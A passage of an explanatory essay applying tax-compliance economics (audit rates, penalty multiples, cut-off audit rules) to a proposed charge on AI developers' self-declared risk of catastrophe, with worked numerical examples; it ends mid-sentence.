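# Audit rates and misreporting penalties for self-declared AI risk

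## How a charge on self-declared AI risk would work

A risk charge is a payment that rises with the danger an activity poses to other people. It can be a tax, a licence fee, an insurance premium or the price of a permit. The idea comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that some businesses impose costs on outsiders, as a factory does with its smoke, and that a tax can make them take those costs into account. Some economists and lawyers now want to apply this reasoning to artificial intelligence. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) say the costs AI developers shift onto others include the risk of catastrophes, such as people losing control of an AI system or someone using one to build a biological weapon. Developers gain from building more powerful models, but their accounts don't reflect the chance of such an event.

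To charge a developer for the risk that its AI system will cause a catastrophe, someone has to estimate that risk. One option is to ask the developer. Self-declared risk is the developer's own statement of how likely its system is to cause a catastrophe. Someone else, such as a tax office, insurer or licensing body, uses that statement to set a charge or premium, or to decide whether to grant permission.

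### Why the developer's own estimate

The argument for asking the developer is that it holds the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that has drafted a model liability bill, says the relevant design, training and safety choices are "locked inside a few frontier AI developers' labs" ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). A government agency could estimate the risk itself, but Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects this to be expensive and doubts that the agency would ever learn as much as the well-funded companies it was assessing.

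Basing the charge on something easy to measure would get around the problem of misreporting, but it can fail to encourage care, as it did in nuclear power. The United States government indemnified nuclear operators against large accidents and charged each plant a fee equal to its maximum power output times a fixed multiplier. Trout points out that this fee could not have encouraged care in anything except the choice of output when the plant was designed. A charge per unit of computing power would have the same weakness, since a careful developer and a reckless one would pay the same if they used the same amount.

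Other proposals would have outsiders estimate the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds on which each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge set by an independent index of safety practices. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own capital. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, would have the frontier companies fund a mutual insurer that reviews its members' incidents. But an insurer or index-maker still has to learn what happens inside the laboratory, and much of that information will come from the developer, so these schemes would still rely partly on self-declaration.

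Trout's own scheme goes furthest to avoid this problem. Developers above a certain scale would pay a mandatory fee for each training run, based on probabilities from a regular survey of experts, including developers. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Under certain assumptions, each respondent's best strategy is to answer honestly if it expects most others to do so. Trout concedes that a developer who must pay the fee has a competing reason to underreport, and can expect its rivals to do the same. He suggests either offering much larger rewards for informative answers or leaving out a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. Leaving it out removes the temptation to underreport, but it also discards the answer of the one respondent with full access to the system and gives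 competitors a reason to overstate the risk to raise the fee. Trout describes the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, because they could all lower their fees by coordinating, but each does better by defecting and raising its rivals' fees. To deter collusion, he proposes heavy fines and modest rewards for whistleblowers. He would also include enough independent experts to outnumber the developers. These experts have no such conflicts of interest, but they presumably know less about the systems.

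A scheme that relies on the developer's private knowledge has to accept that the developer has a financial interest in the answer. Every reduction in the declared risk lowers the bill, and nothing in the charge itself pushes the other way. The result is understatement, where the developer declares less risk than its own evidence supports. This need not involve lying. A company has good reason to check a surprisingly high estimate and much less reason to check a low one, so careless and honest errors will also tend to understate the risk.

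### The vocabulary, borrowed from income tax

Tax authorities have long faced this problem because they ask people to report their own earnings. In *Tax Compliance and Enforcement*, a survey of the research, Slemrod (2018) divides a tax system into rules about what is taxed and at what rate, rules about who must send in the money and when, and rules for enforcement. Most of the terms needed here come from the enforcement rules.

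Suppose a self-employed house painter earns $80,000 in a year and owes tax at 25 percent (the figures are invented). If she declares only $60,000 on her tax return, she evades $5,000 in tax. An audit checks the return against other evidence, such as bank statements, invoices and what customers remember. The audit rate, *a*, is the probability that the tax authority audits a given declaration. If it audits one return in twenty, *a* is 0.05.

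An audit can fail. Customers who paid cash leave few traces, and an examiner may come away suspicious but without a case. The proof rate, *d*, is the probability that an audit, once made, proves an understatement that exists. If *d* is 0.6, the painter's detection probability is

*p* = *a* × *d* = 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03,

or 3 percent. Detection in this sense always means proof. What influences the painter, though, is the probability she believes in, which may be quite different. Slemrod cites a finding that the US tax authority issues a disproportionate number of press releases about enforcement in the weeks before the filing deadline, apparently to work on that belief.

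If the authority proves the understatement, she owes the missing $5,000 plus a penalty. The penalty rate, θ, is the penalty as a multiple of the charge evaded, so a θ of 0.5 adds $2,500. Whether honesty costs her less depends on both *p* and θ, in a way the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo worked out in 1972.

An employee has far less room to underreport income than a self-employed painter. Her employer reports her wages directly to the tax authority, an arrangement known as third-party reporting, and Slemrod puts the probability of detection for unreported wages close to one in most countries. The probability is generally much lower for self-employment income, though it rises with the amount left out. An AI developer that declares its own risk is in the painter's position, because no third party reports that risk to the authority.

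Two further terms concern later payments. A true-up recalculates the charge and collects any shortfall, usually with interest. For example, someone might pay tax in instalments based on estimated income, then settle the difference once the year's accounts are complete. A true-up implies no fault and, unlike a penalty, takes back only what the declarer gained. A clawback recovers money already paid out, such as a tax refund issued in error or an executive's bonus based on profits that the company later admits were wrong.

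### What a low estimate is worth today

No known law charges an AI developer according to the probability of catastrophe it declares. The AI taxes now under discussion in the United States are based on things that are easier to observe. Faivre and Cen's list of them includes a one-time tax on the stock of large AI companies, which Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, and a Virginia tax on the electricity that data centres use, which state lawmakers have approved. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that governments require developers to insure against specific catastrophic risks, but says that the methods a government might use to price that cover by risk still need considerable work.

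Existing laws require reports instead of a charge. California's 2025 frontier AI statute, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and lets government bodies check their claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks, and the European Union has its own reporting rules. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026.

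Under rules like these, a low estimate saves a developer no tax, but it may save delay, expense and unwelcome attention. The federal proposals would give developers more reason to keep their estimates low. Senate negotiators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). A draft bill from the AI developer Anthropic goes further, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Independent evaluators who found an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge to halt the model. A developer would therefore have good reason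 to want its evaluators' findings to fall below that threshold. Developers already have reason to fear government intervention, since in June 2026 Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

Companies and their leaders state high risks more readily when no charge depends on the figure. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25 percent. Citing Reuters, it also reports that the company's draft share prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The 25 percent appears to concern AI as a whole, not one company's system in one year, so a company could not use it in a declaration. A prospectus also exists partly to protect its issuer from investors who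 might later complain that they had no warning. Faivre and Cen add that developers often benefit from claiming that their models are more powerful than others. A charge based on declared risk would instead give developers a reason to declare lower figures.

### An invented example

Suppose one developer's system has a true risk of 1 in 1,000 each year of causing a catastrophe. The authority has assessed the harm at $100 billion, and the developer declares only the probability. These figures are invented and don't estimate any real company's risk. Trout's scheme divides the work similarly: a government agency estimates the damage, and the survey estimates the likelihood. For scale, a Lawfare article on AI liability puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion.

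The charge equals expected harm, the probability multiplied by the damage, which is the standard that Pigou's reasoning suggests. An honest developer therefore pays

1/1,000 × $100 billion = $100 million a year.

If it declares 1 in 10,000 instead, it pays $10 million and saves $90 million a year, or $900 million over a decade if the declaration stands. Declaring 1 in 100,000 would save only another $9 million a year. A developer that understates its risk can therefore get most of the savings with an optimistic estimate and has little need for an absurdly low one.

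Suppose the authority audits the declaration and proves the understatement. The developer then owes a true-up of $90 million, before interest, and a penalty rate of 1 adds another $90 million. Counting the $10 million already paid, its total bill for the year is $190 million, compared with the $100 million it would have paid if it had declared its risk accurately.

Understatement also weakens the developer's incentive to make its system safer, which the charge is meant to create. For example, a safety measure that costs $30 million a year and halves the true risk would cut an honest developer's charge from $100 million to $50 million, for a net saving of $20 million. A developer that always declares a tenth of its true risk would see its charge fall only from $10 million to $5 million, so it would not buy the measure. Society would then bear $50 million a year in expected harm that the $30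 million measure would have prevented.

### Where the comparison with income tax may fail

Fifty years of tax research applies to this example only as far as a risk declaration resembles a tax return, and the resemblance is doubtful in three ways. There is no record of the true risk figure, the declarers are a few very large firms, and the worst outcome may leave nobody to collect a penalty.

An examiner could in principle check the painter's $80,000 by adding up the prices of her jobs, but there is no such record for the 1 in 1,000. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of AI catastrophe "inherently speculative", and the passing of time does little to resolve the uncertainty. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.0 percent if the true risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, and 99.9 percent if it is 1 in 10,000. A decade without one would therefore barely help an auditor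 tell an honest declaration from a false one. The auditor has to examine what the developer knew and how it reasoned, which is why the definition of understatement refers to the developer's own evidence. The value of *d*, which is how often such an audit could prove anything, is perhaps the least certain quantity in the scheme.

A tax authority with millions of returns can examine only a fraction of them, while an authority with half a dozen developers could examine every declaration every year. The audit rate would then be 1, and the detection probability would equal the proof rate. But most of what economists know about honest declaration concerns people like the painter. Slemrod thinks the standard theory fits individuals and small, single-owner businesses, but finds its application to big business less clear. The theory assumes a taxpayer who dislikes gambling, whereas a large public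 company should arguably care only about the average outcome. Other things may restrain such a company, such as fear for its reputation. Slemrod and Michelle Hanlon found that share prices fall on average when news breaks that a company has used tax shelters, and tend to fall further for retailers. Large companies can also lobby over the rules, and Faivre and Cen list political capture among the dangers of AI taxes generally.

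Finally, a penalty works only if the declarer can pay it and an authority can collect it. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay all it owes, and the Lawfare article argues that no AI company could cover catastrophic damage by itself. If the developer in the example had $40 billion in assets, a $100 billion catastrophe would exhaust them and leave victims with $60 billion in uncompensated losses. A further penalty for understating the risk would collect nothing, so the prospect of it would not have deterred anyone. Insurance or a government backstop can raise the amount that can be paid, up to a point, but Trout observes that governments are also judgment-proof against an existential risk. The authority would therefore have to prove the understatement and collect the penalty before any catastrophe, while the developer can still reply that nothing has gone wrong.

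## The Allingham–Sandmo model of honest declaration

Economic research on false tax returns grew out of a general theory of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that a person breaks the law when doing so promises more than spending the same time and money on something else. On this view criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else, but face different benefits and costs. An offender has a probability *p* of conviction and, if convicted, suffers a punishment *f*, which Becker expresses in money so that he can compare a prison term with a fine. If the offender would otherwise end up with *Y*, including the proceeds of the crime, the crime is worth

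*p* × U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × U(*Y*).

U is utility, a measure of how much a sum of money matters to the person who has it. The formula gives expected utility, the average of the utilities of the good and bad outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Raising either *p* or *f* lowers expected utility and so discourages crime.

### A tax return as a gamble

Allingham and Sandmo applied this reasoning to the tax return in 1972. The self-employed painter has a true income of $80,000, written ȳ, and chooses an amount *y* to declare. She pays tax at a rate *t*, here 25 percent, on what she declares. With probability *p* the authority proves that she hid the rest, ȳ − *y*. In the original version of the model she then pays a set amount *k* for every hidden dollar, which replaces the ordinary tax on that dollar and exceeds it. She therefore ends the year with one of two sums:

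- *G* = ȳ − *ty* if nobody proves anything
- *B* = ȳ − *ty* − *k*(ȳ − *y*) if the authority proves the understatement

Her expected utility is (1 − *p*) × U(*G*) + *p* × U(*B*), and she picks the *y* that makes it largest. Declaring one more dollar costs her *t* if she would have escaped and saves her *k* − *t* if she would have been caught. At her best choice the two effects balance:

*p* × (*k* − *t*) × U′(*B*) = (1 − *p*) × *t* × U′(*G*).

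Economists call an equation like this a first-order condition. U′ is marginal utility, the value to her of one extra dollar. Allingham and Sandmo assume it falls as she gets richer, which makes her risk-averse, so losing $1,000 hurts her more than gaining $1,000 pleases her.

To see whether she hides anything at all, suppose she has declared everything and is thinking about hiding one dollar. At that point *G* and *B* are equal, so U′(*G*) and U′(*B*) cancel. What remains is a comparison of money: she hides the dollar if

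*p* × *k* < *t*,

which means that the expected penalty per dollar hidden is less than the tax rate. With a detection probability of 3 percent and *k* at 37.5 cents, the expected penalty is about 1.1 cents and the tax saved is 25 cents. To keep her fully honest, *k* would have to be at least $8.33 for each dollar hidden.

Risk aversion does not affect this result, because the stake on a single dollar is too small for caution to matter, but it does affect how much she hides. Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *k* is 75 cents, so the expected penalty is 22.5 cents, a little below the tax rate. If her utility is the logarithm of her money, a common textbook choice, the equation implies that she hides $12,000 of her $80,000. A taxpayer who cared only about the average outcome would hide all of it.

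### Yitzhaki's correction

Most tax laws set the penalty as a percentage of the tax evaded. In 1974 the economist Shlomo Yitzhaki pointed out that this changes what happens when the tax rate rises. A caught taxpayer then pays *k* = (1 + θ) × *t* per hidden dollar. Putting this into the condition *p* × *k* < *t* cancels the tax rate, and the painter hides some income if

*p*(1 + θ) < 1.

In the original model, a higher tax rate has opposing effects on how much income the taxpayer hides. She has reason to hide more because each hidden dollar saves more tax while the penalty on it stays the same. But the higher rate also makes her poorer, and Allingham and Sandmo think poorer people probably take smaller risks with their money, which gives her reason to hide less. Yitzhaki's version removes the reason to hide more because the penalty rises in proportion to the tax saved.

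At a tax rate of 25 percent, a *k* of 75 cents is the same as a θ of 2, so the painter hides $12,000 under either version. If the rate rises to 30 percent, she hides about $31,100 with *k* still at 75 cents, or about $9,300 with θ still at 2.

Yitzhaki's model therefore implies that people declare more when taxes rise, but most of the evidence suggests they declare less. Freire-Serén and Panadés survey the research in *Do Higher Tax Rates Encourage/Discourage Tax Compliance?* (2013). Charles Clotfelter estimated from some 47,000 American tax returns for 1969 that cutting the marginal rate (the rate on the last dollar earned) by a tenth would reduce evasion by 5 to 8 percent. James Poterba found that Americans reported a smaller share of their capital gains between 1965 and 1982 when the tax on those gains was higher. Farrokh Nourzad and Steven Crane found more evasion with higher marginal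 rates but less with higher average rates, which fits the idea that people who feel poorer take fewer risks. However, Slemrod could not confirm the link between tax rates and evasion in returns for 1977, and Freire-Serén and Panadés conclude that the relationship remains ambiguous.

In a risk charge, the assessed harm corresponds to the tax rate. If the authority decides that a catastrophe would cost $200 billion instead of $100 billion, the charge for a declared risk of 1 in 1,000 doubles to $200 million. A penalty set as a multiple of the evaded charge rises in proportion, but a fixed fine stays the same. Suppose the law sets the fine at $210 million and the authority proves three understatements in ten. A developer that evades $90 million expects to pay 0.3 × ($90 million + $210 million) = $90 million, so it gains nothing on average. After the charge doubles, the same false declaration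 evades $180 million, but the developer expects to pay only 0.3 × ($180 million + $210 million) = $117 million.

### The honesty condition

The calculation is simplest for a developer that is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average result. Call the charge it evades *S*. With probability 1 − *p* it keeps *S*. With probability *p* it hands *S* back and pays θ × *S* as well. Its average gain is

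(1 − *p*) × *S* − *p* × θ × *S* = *S* × [1 − *p*(1 + θ)].

Understating the risk gains nothing on average if

*p*(1 + θ) ≥ 1, or equivalently θ ≥ 1/*p* − 1.

In the running example, the true risk is 1 in 1,000, the developer declares 1 in 10,000, and it evades $90 million a year. Suppose the authority audits every declaration, so that *a* = 1, and proves an existing understatement three times in ten, so that *d* = 0.3. Then *p* = 0.3 and θ must be at least 1/0.3 − 1 = 2.33. At that minimum, the developer would owe a penalty of $210 million on top of the $90 million true-up. It has a 70% chance of keeping $90 million and a 30% chance of losing $210 million, so its expected gain and expected loss are both $63 million.

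The penalty needed rises steeply as proof becomes less likely:

| Detection probability *p* | Lowest θ that removes the gain | Penalty on $90 million evaded | True-up plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | $10 million | $100 million |
| 0.5 | 1 | $90 million | $180 million |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | $210 million | $300 million |
| 0.1 | 9 | $810 million | $900 million |
| 0.01 | 99 | $8.9 billion | $9 billion |
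| 0.003 | 332 | $29.9 billion | $30 billion |

These penalties are a minimum. In much of the theory of law enforcement, the ideal fine does not deter every violation. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a firm that can either pollute or pay to carry its waste to a disposal site. If the expected fine equals the harm, the firm pollutes only when disposal would cost more than the harm, which leaves society better off. A false risk declaration has no such benefit, because the developer saves exactly what the public loses. The authority therefore has no reason to want any understatement, and since it doesn't know *p* exactly, it should probably set θ above the minimum. If it assumes a *d* of 0.3 and the true figure is 0.15, a θ of 2.33 leaves the developer with an average gain of $45 million a year.

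American tax penalties would fall well short of this. The Internal Revenue Code adds 20 percent of the underpaid tax for negligence or a substantial understatement (section 6662) and 75 percent for civil fraud (section 6663). Under the honesty condition, a θ of 0.2 deters misreporting only if *p* is at least 0.83, and a θ of 0.75 only if *p* is at least 0.57. With *p* at 0.3, the developer in the example would gain an average of $42.75 million a year by understating its risk if it faced the 75 percent penalty, and $57.6 million if it faced the 20 percent penalty.

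These low penalties can work for wages because employers report them, so a country can collect most of its income tax with hardly any penalties. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, report that Danish examiners rarely impose fines because it is hard to tell an honest mistake from deliberate fraud. A Danish taxpayer who has underreported usually pays only the missing tax, plus interest if she delays. If the authority only ever collects the missing amount, θ is zero and the honesty condition requires *p* to be 1, so a risk charge enforced this way would deter understatement only if auditors proved every case.

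Restricting penalties to proven fraud also raises the penalty needed. Suppose auditors prove three understatements in ten, but can show that only one of those three was deliberate. The developer then pays the true-up with probability 0.3 and the penalty with probability 0.1. To remove the gain, 0.3 + 0.1 × θ must be at least 1, so θ must be at least 7 and the penalty at least $630 million.

The condition also assumes that an audit proves either the whole understatement or nothing. Rablen (2014), in *Audit Probability Versus Effectiveness*, lets an audit find only a share of what the taxpayer hid, which seems closer to what would happen with a risk estimate. An auditor might show from internal test results that the developer should have declared at least 4 in 10,000, but be unable to prove that it should have declared 1 in 1,000. The proven shortfall would then be $30 million of the $90 million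 evaded. With a θ of 0.75, the developer would pay $52.5 million and still be $37.5 million better off than if it had declared honestly. If audits typically proved a third of the shortfall, θ would have to be at least 2 even if every audit succeeded to that extent.

### When larger understatements are easier to prove

So far we have assumed that *p* is the same for a small lie and a large one. If that were true, a risk-neutral taxpayer would declare either everything or nothing. Critics of the model emphasize this prediction because audit rates and penalties are low in most countries, yet most people pay most of their tax. Kleven and colleagues cite a survey by James Andreoni, Brian Erard and Jonathan Feinstein, which concluded that the theory greatly overpredicts cheating. Some researchers attribute the higher compliance to guilt, patriotism or social norms.

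Kleven and colleagues show that the model can account for much of this honesty if *p* depends on the amount declared. They write it as *p*(*y*), which falls as *y* rises, because a taxpayer who hides more gives the authority more reason to be suspicious and more evidence to find. A risk-neutral taxpayer then keeps, on average,

ȳ − *ty* − *p*(*y*) × (1 + θ) × *t* × (ȳ − *y*).

The last term is the tax and penalty she expects to pay on what she hid. Hiding one more dollar saves her *t*. It costs her *p*(*y*) × (1 + θ) × *t* on that dollar. It also makes the authority slightly more likely to catch her, by −*p*′(*y*), where *p*′(*y*) is the change in the probability for each extra dollar declared and is negative. That increase applies to all the income she has already hidden, ȳ − *y*. She stops hiding more when the cost equals the saving. Dividing both sides by *t* gives

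[*p*(*y*) − *p*′(*y*)(ȳ − *y*)] × (1 + θ) = 1.

There is a shorter way to write this. Let ε be the percentage by which *p* rises when the hidden amount rises by 1 percent. Then

*p* × (1 + θ) × (1 + ε) = 1.

If *p* is constant, ε is zero and this becomes the simple honesty condition. If ε is large, a taxpayer may hide very little even when *p* and θ are small. She may limit what she hides even when θ is zero, because hiding more makes her more likely to have to pay the tax on everything she hid.

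Suppose the probability of proving the AI developer's understatement rises in proportion to the charge evaded and reaches 0.3 at $90 million. With θ at 2.33, the developer's average gain from evading *S* million dollars is *S* − *S*²/90. This gain is largest, at $22.5 million, when *S* is 45, so the developer declares a risk of 5.5 in 10,000 and pays $55 million instead of $100 million. The detection probability is then only 0.15, which makes *p*(1 + θ) equal to 0.5. Someone who applied the simple condition to these values of *p* and θ would wrongly expect the developer to declare as little as it could.

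In this example the developer still understates its risk by nearly half. A penalty that removes the gain from a large understatement can leave a smaller one profitable, because auditors rarely prove small ones. Full honesty requires *p*(1 + θ) to be at least 1 for the smallest understatement too. That is probably impossible for AI risk, because careful analysts with the same evidence could easily differ by more than the gap between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,100. An authority could instead accept a margin of error and concentrate on proving larger understatements, provided it knew that declarations would tend to fall at the low end of that margin.

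Kleven and colleagues also predict that a taxpayer will first declare the income that is most likely to be detected. She hides only income that is less likely to be detected, and may declare some of that too. Their Danish audits broadly support this. An AI developer could do the same with its risk estimate. It would have good reason to be accurate about anything outsiders could check, such as published test results, and optimistic about anything only its own staff knew, such as how often its safeguards failed in internal trials.

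### Becker's case for rare audits and very high fines

If only *p*(1 + θ) matters, an authority could choose a high audit rate with a modest penalty, or a low audit rate with an enormous one. Audits cost money, while a fine only transfers it and costs society almost nothing beyond the expense of collection. Becker concluded that, if offenders are risk-neutral or risk-averse, the cheapest policy is to bring *p* as close to zero as possible and raise the fine to compensate. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm summed this up as hanging offenders with probability zero. Polinsky and Shavell prove the result for risk-neutral offenders. If the fine is less than the offender's entire wealth, the state can raise it and spend less on detection without changing the offender's incentives, so the best fine takes everything the offender owns. They add that many scholars have found this unrealistic.

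Following this advice would do little for a risk charge, because there are so few developers that auditing them rarely would save little work. It would also require the authority to threaten the penalties at the bottom of the table, which raises several difficulties.

The first limit is the developer's wealth. To deter an understatement, the amount the authority collects after proof, multiplied by *p*, must be at least *S*. If the most it can collect is *W*, then *p* must be at least *S*/*W*. A developer with $40 billion in assets that evades $90 million needs a *p* of at least 0.225 percent, so with *d* at 0.3 the authority could audit it about once in 130 years. A start-up with $500 million in assets that evades the same amount needs a *p* of at least 18 percent, which requires an audit in at least three years out of five. For a start-up with $200 million, *p* would have to be at least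 45 percent, which is impossible when *d* is 0.3, however often the authority audits. Becker recognised that fines fail when offenders lack the resources to pay, and thought prison or other punishments would then have to supplement them. The problem is far worse when a catastrophe has already used up the developer's assets.

High penalties also fall on honest developers. Suppose a developer honestly declares 1 in 1,000, but each audit has a 2 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it should have declared 2 in 1,000, a supposed shortfall of $100 million. If the authority audits every year and sets θ at 2.33, the developer faces a wrongful bill of $333 million about once in fifty years. If the authority audits one year in a hundred and sets θ at 332, the wrongful bill is $33.3 billion, about once in 5,000 years. The average cost is the same, $6.7 million a year, but the larger bill would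 take most of the assets of a $40 billion company. Polinsky and Shavell show that very high fines lose their advantage when the people exposed to them dislike risk, and they note that mistakes by the authorities expose even those who comply to such fines.

Judges or juries may also be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe, as Becker acknowledged, and Polinsky and Shavell cite later work by Andreoni on the same point. In that case raising θ lowers *d*. Suppose an authority raises θ from 2.33 to 9 and its proof rate drops from 0.3 to 0.08 because courts now demand much stronger evidence. Then *p*(1 + θ) falls from 1 to 0.8, so the harsher penalty deters less.

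Public opinion may limit penalties before a case reaches court. Rablen argues that fines have to seem proportionate to the offence, so he assumes a tax authority can't change the fine rate in the short run. He cites a survey in which people ranked tax evasion as only slightly more serious than stealing a bicycle. People might well judge a false statement about catastrophic risk more harshly, which would make a θ of 2 or 3 easier to justify. A θ of 332 would still be hard to defend for an error that had not yet injured anyone.

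Finally, a high penalty gives the developer a stronger reason to avoid detection. Polinsky and Shavell mention this as a general objection, and it may apply especially to AI risk because the proof has to come from the developer's own evidence. A developer could protect itself by running fewer dangerous-capability tests or keeping fewer notes. Penalties large enough to threaten the company would give it more reason to avoid learning about risks, unless the rules also required the tests.

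### Whether a company behaves like a cautious taxpayer

Allingham and Sandmo assume that the taxpayer dislikes risk, which is reasonable for a painter who might lose her house. Slemrod doubts that this applies to large public companies, because their shareholders bear the loss. An investor with shares in a hundred companies loses little when one of them pays a fine, and would want each to take any gamble that pays off on average. The same is true of a venture capital fund with stakes in many start-ups.

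For a wealthy developer, though, caution makes very little difference to the penalty needed. Suppose the company with $40 billion in assets had the same logarithmic utility as the painter. With *p* at 0.3, a penalty of $210 million removes a risk-neutral company's gain on the $90 million understatement. The cautious company would still choose the whole understatement if the penalty were $208 million. The sums at stake are so small compared with its assets that it treats them almost as a risk-neutral company would. Caution would matter only if a penalty threatened a large part of what the company owned.

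This makes *p*(1 + θ) ≥ 1 the sensible starting point for large developers. Kleven and colleagues note that risk-neutral taxpayers are more inclined to evade than risk-averse ones, so a penalty that deters risk-neutral developers also deters risk-averse ones. It may not deter a developer that likes risk. A developer that is close to bankruptcy or losing a race to its rivals may prefer a gamble that could save it, since its shareholders can't lose more than they have invested. Becker showed that people who like risk respond more to a higher probability of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in the punishment, and he interpreted the evidence on serious crimes in the United States as showing that most offenders liked risk. To deter such developers, the authority would do better to audit more often or improve its chances of proving misreporting than to raise the penalty.

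The people who write the declaration may also have different incentives from the shareholders. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's profit gains immediately from a low risk charge, while a penalty imposed five years later falls on whoever owns the company then. For her, θ could be close to zero even if the company's θ is 2.33. By contrast, a founder with most of her wealth in the company may be as cautious as the painter.

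## Which declarations to audit, and how often

The honesty condition gives the detection probability that makes a false declaration unprofitable, but an authority still has to choose which declarations to audit. The simplest rule is to pick them at random, with the same chance for each. This is rarely the cheapest rule, because it spends money on some declarations that are not worth checking.

Suppose 40 companies each have a true risk of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and so owe $100 million or $10 million a year. An audit always proves an understatement if there is one, and θ is 3, so an audit rate of 25 percent removes the gain from lying. Under a uniform lottery, the authority audits ten companies a year. But a company that declares 1 in 1,000 cannot be understating its risk, because that is the highest risk any of them has. If 24 companies declare 1 in 1,000, the authority needs to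 audit only a quarter of the other 16, which is four companies. This deters lying as well as ten audits did, because any company that understates its risk is among the 16.

### Auditing only the low declarations

Economists use the term costly state verification for problems in which one party knows an outcome and the other can learn it only by paying to check. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a firm that raises money for a project and alone sees how it turns out. The firm and its investor agree in advance which results will trigger a check. For all other results, the firm must pay the same fixed sum, because otherwise it would report whichever unchecked result cost it least. Townsend showed that under the best contract of this kind, the investor checks only results below a certain level. An ordinary bond works this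 way, since the firm pays a fixed return unless it declares bankruptcy, and outsiders go through its books only if it does.

*Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1985) applies similar reasoning to tax. Under its cut-off rule, the authority audits people who report income below a set level and no one else. Reinganum and Wilde found that this rule never does worse than random auditing, and that it is the cheapest way to get truthful reports when everyone owes the same lump sum.

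The cut-off rule has a serious weakness when applied to a risk charge, which is supposed to rise with risk. Suppose the authority audits every declaration below 1 in 2,000 and none above it. Developers with true risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500 will both declare exactly 1 in 2,000 and pay $50 million, instead of $100 million and $200 million respectively. Nobody falsely declares a risk below the cut-off, but the more dangerous developer gains nothing by halving its risk, because its bill would stay at $50 million. A tax collector who only wants revenue may accept this, but a risk charge is supposed to reward developers for reducing their risk.

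The authority also has to decide what counts as low. Border and Sobel (1987) point out in *Samurai Accountant* that a tax collector can apply such a rule within groups, for example people in one occupation. An AI authority could likewise compare systems of similar capability. A declaration of 1 in 100,000 might be unremarkable for a small model but a good reason to audit a leading one.

### Random audits with rebates for the honest

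Townsend noticed that his fixed rule could be improved on, because checking some results at random can leave both sides better off. Border and Sobel worked out what the best random scheme looks like. Their title comes from a Kurosawa film in which brigands demand tribute from a village, and their model has the same problem at its centre: the brigands can't see how much each villager owns and have to pay to find out. In one example villagers own 1, 2 or 3 units, and an audit costs the brigands 1 unit. The scheme that raises the most after audit costs is this one:

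| Villager's wealth | Share of villagers | Payment demanded | Audit rate | Payment if an audit confirms the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2.2 | 0 | – |

A villager who owns 3 units and admits it keeps 0.8. If he claims to own 2, he keeps 1 unit four times in five and loses everything otherwise, which averages 0.8. If he claims to own 1, he keeps 2 units two times in five, which also averages 0.8. He therefore gains nothing by lying. The brigands audit 35 villagers in every hundred, whereas a uniform lottery with the same payments would have to audit 60.

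The villager with 2 units gets all his tribute back if an audit shows that he told the truth. A liar can never collect this rebate, so it rewards honesty without making lying more attractive. Border and Sobel had to cap these rebates, because otherwise the brigands would do best by promising enormous rewards with tiny probabilities, and nobody would believe them. In 1989, the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png also found that under very general conditions a tax authority should audit some reports at random and reward the taxpayers it finds honest.

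Both results assume that audits always uncover the truth, so rebates are much less promising for AI risk, where audits can miss understatements. Take the developer that owes $100 million and declares a risk that costs it $10 million. The authority audits it every year, proves an understatement three times in ten and charges a θ of 0.75. To ensure through rewards alone that honesty costs the developer no more than lying, the authority would have to give $142.5 million, more than the whole charge, to every developer that passed its audit, because a liar would also pass and collect the reward seven times in ten.

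### The temptation to stop auditing

All these schemes assume that the authority carries out the audits it announces. If a scheme works, everyone declares honestly, audits find nothing, and the authority could save money by quietly stopping them. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, argue that taxpayers will anticipate this and ignore the announcement. They call such announcements "empty threats" and instead model taxpayers reporting first and the tax authority then deciding whether an audit is worth its cost.

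Suppose half of a large group of developers have a true risk of 1 in 1,000 and the other half 1 in 10,000. An audit costs the authority $10 million and always succeeds. With θ at 2.33, the authority collects $300 million, including the true-up, for each proven understatement. If nobody lied, no audit would pay for itself, so the authority would stop auditing and developers would start lying. If many lied, the authority would audit everyone who declared a low risk, and they would stop lying. In equilibrium, neither side gains by changing course, and one low declaration in 30 is false, so the average audit recovers the $10 million it costs. The authority audits 30 percent of low declarations, the rate at which a developer does equally well by lying or telling the truth.

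In general, the fraction of high-risk developers who lie, among those willing to lie at all, is

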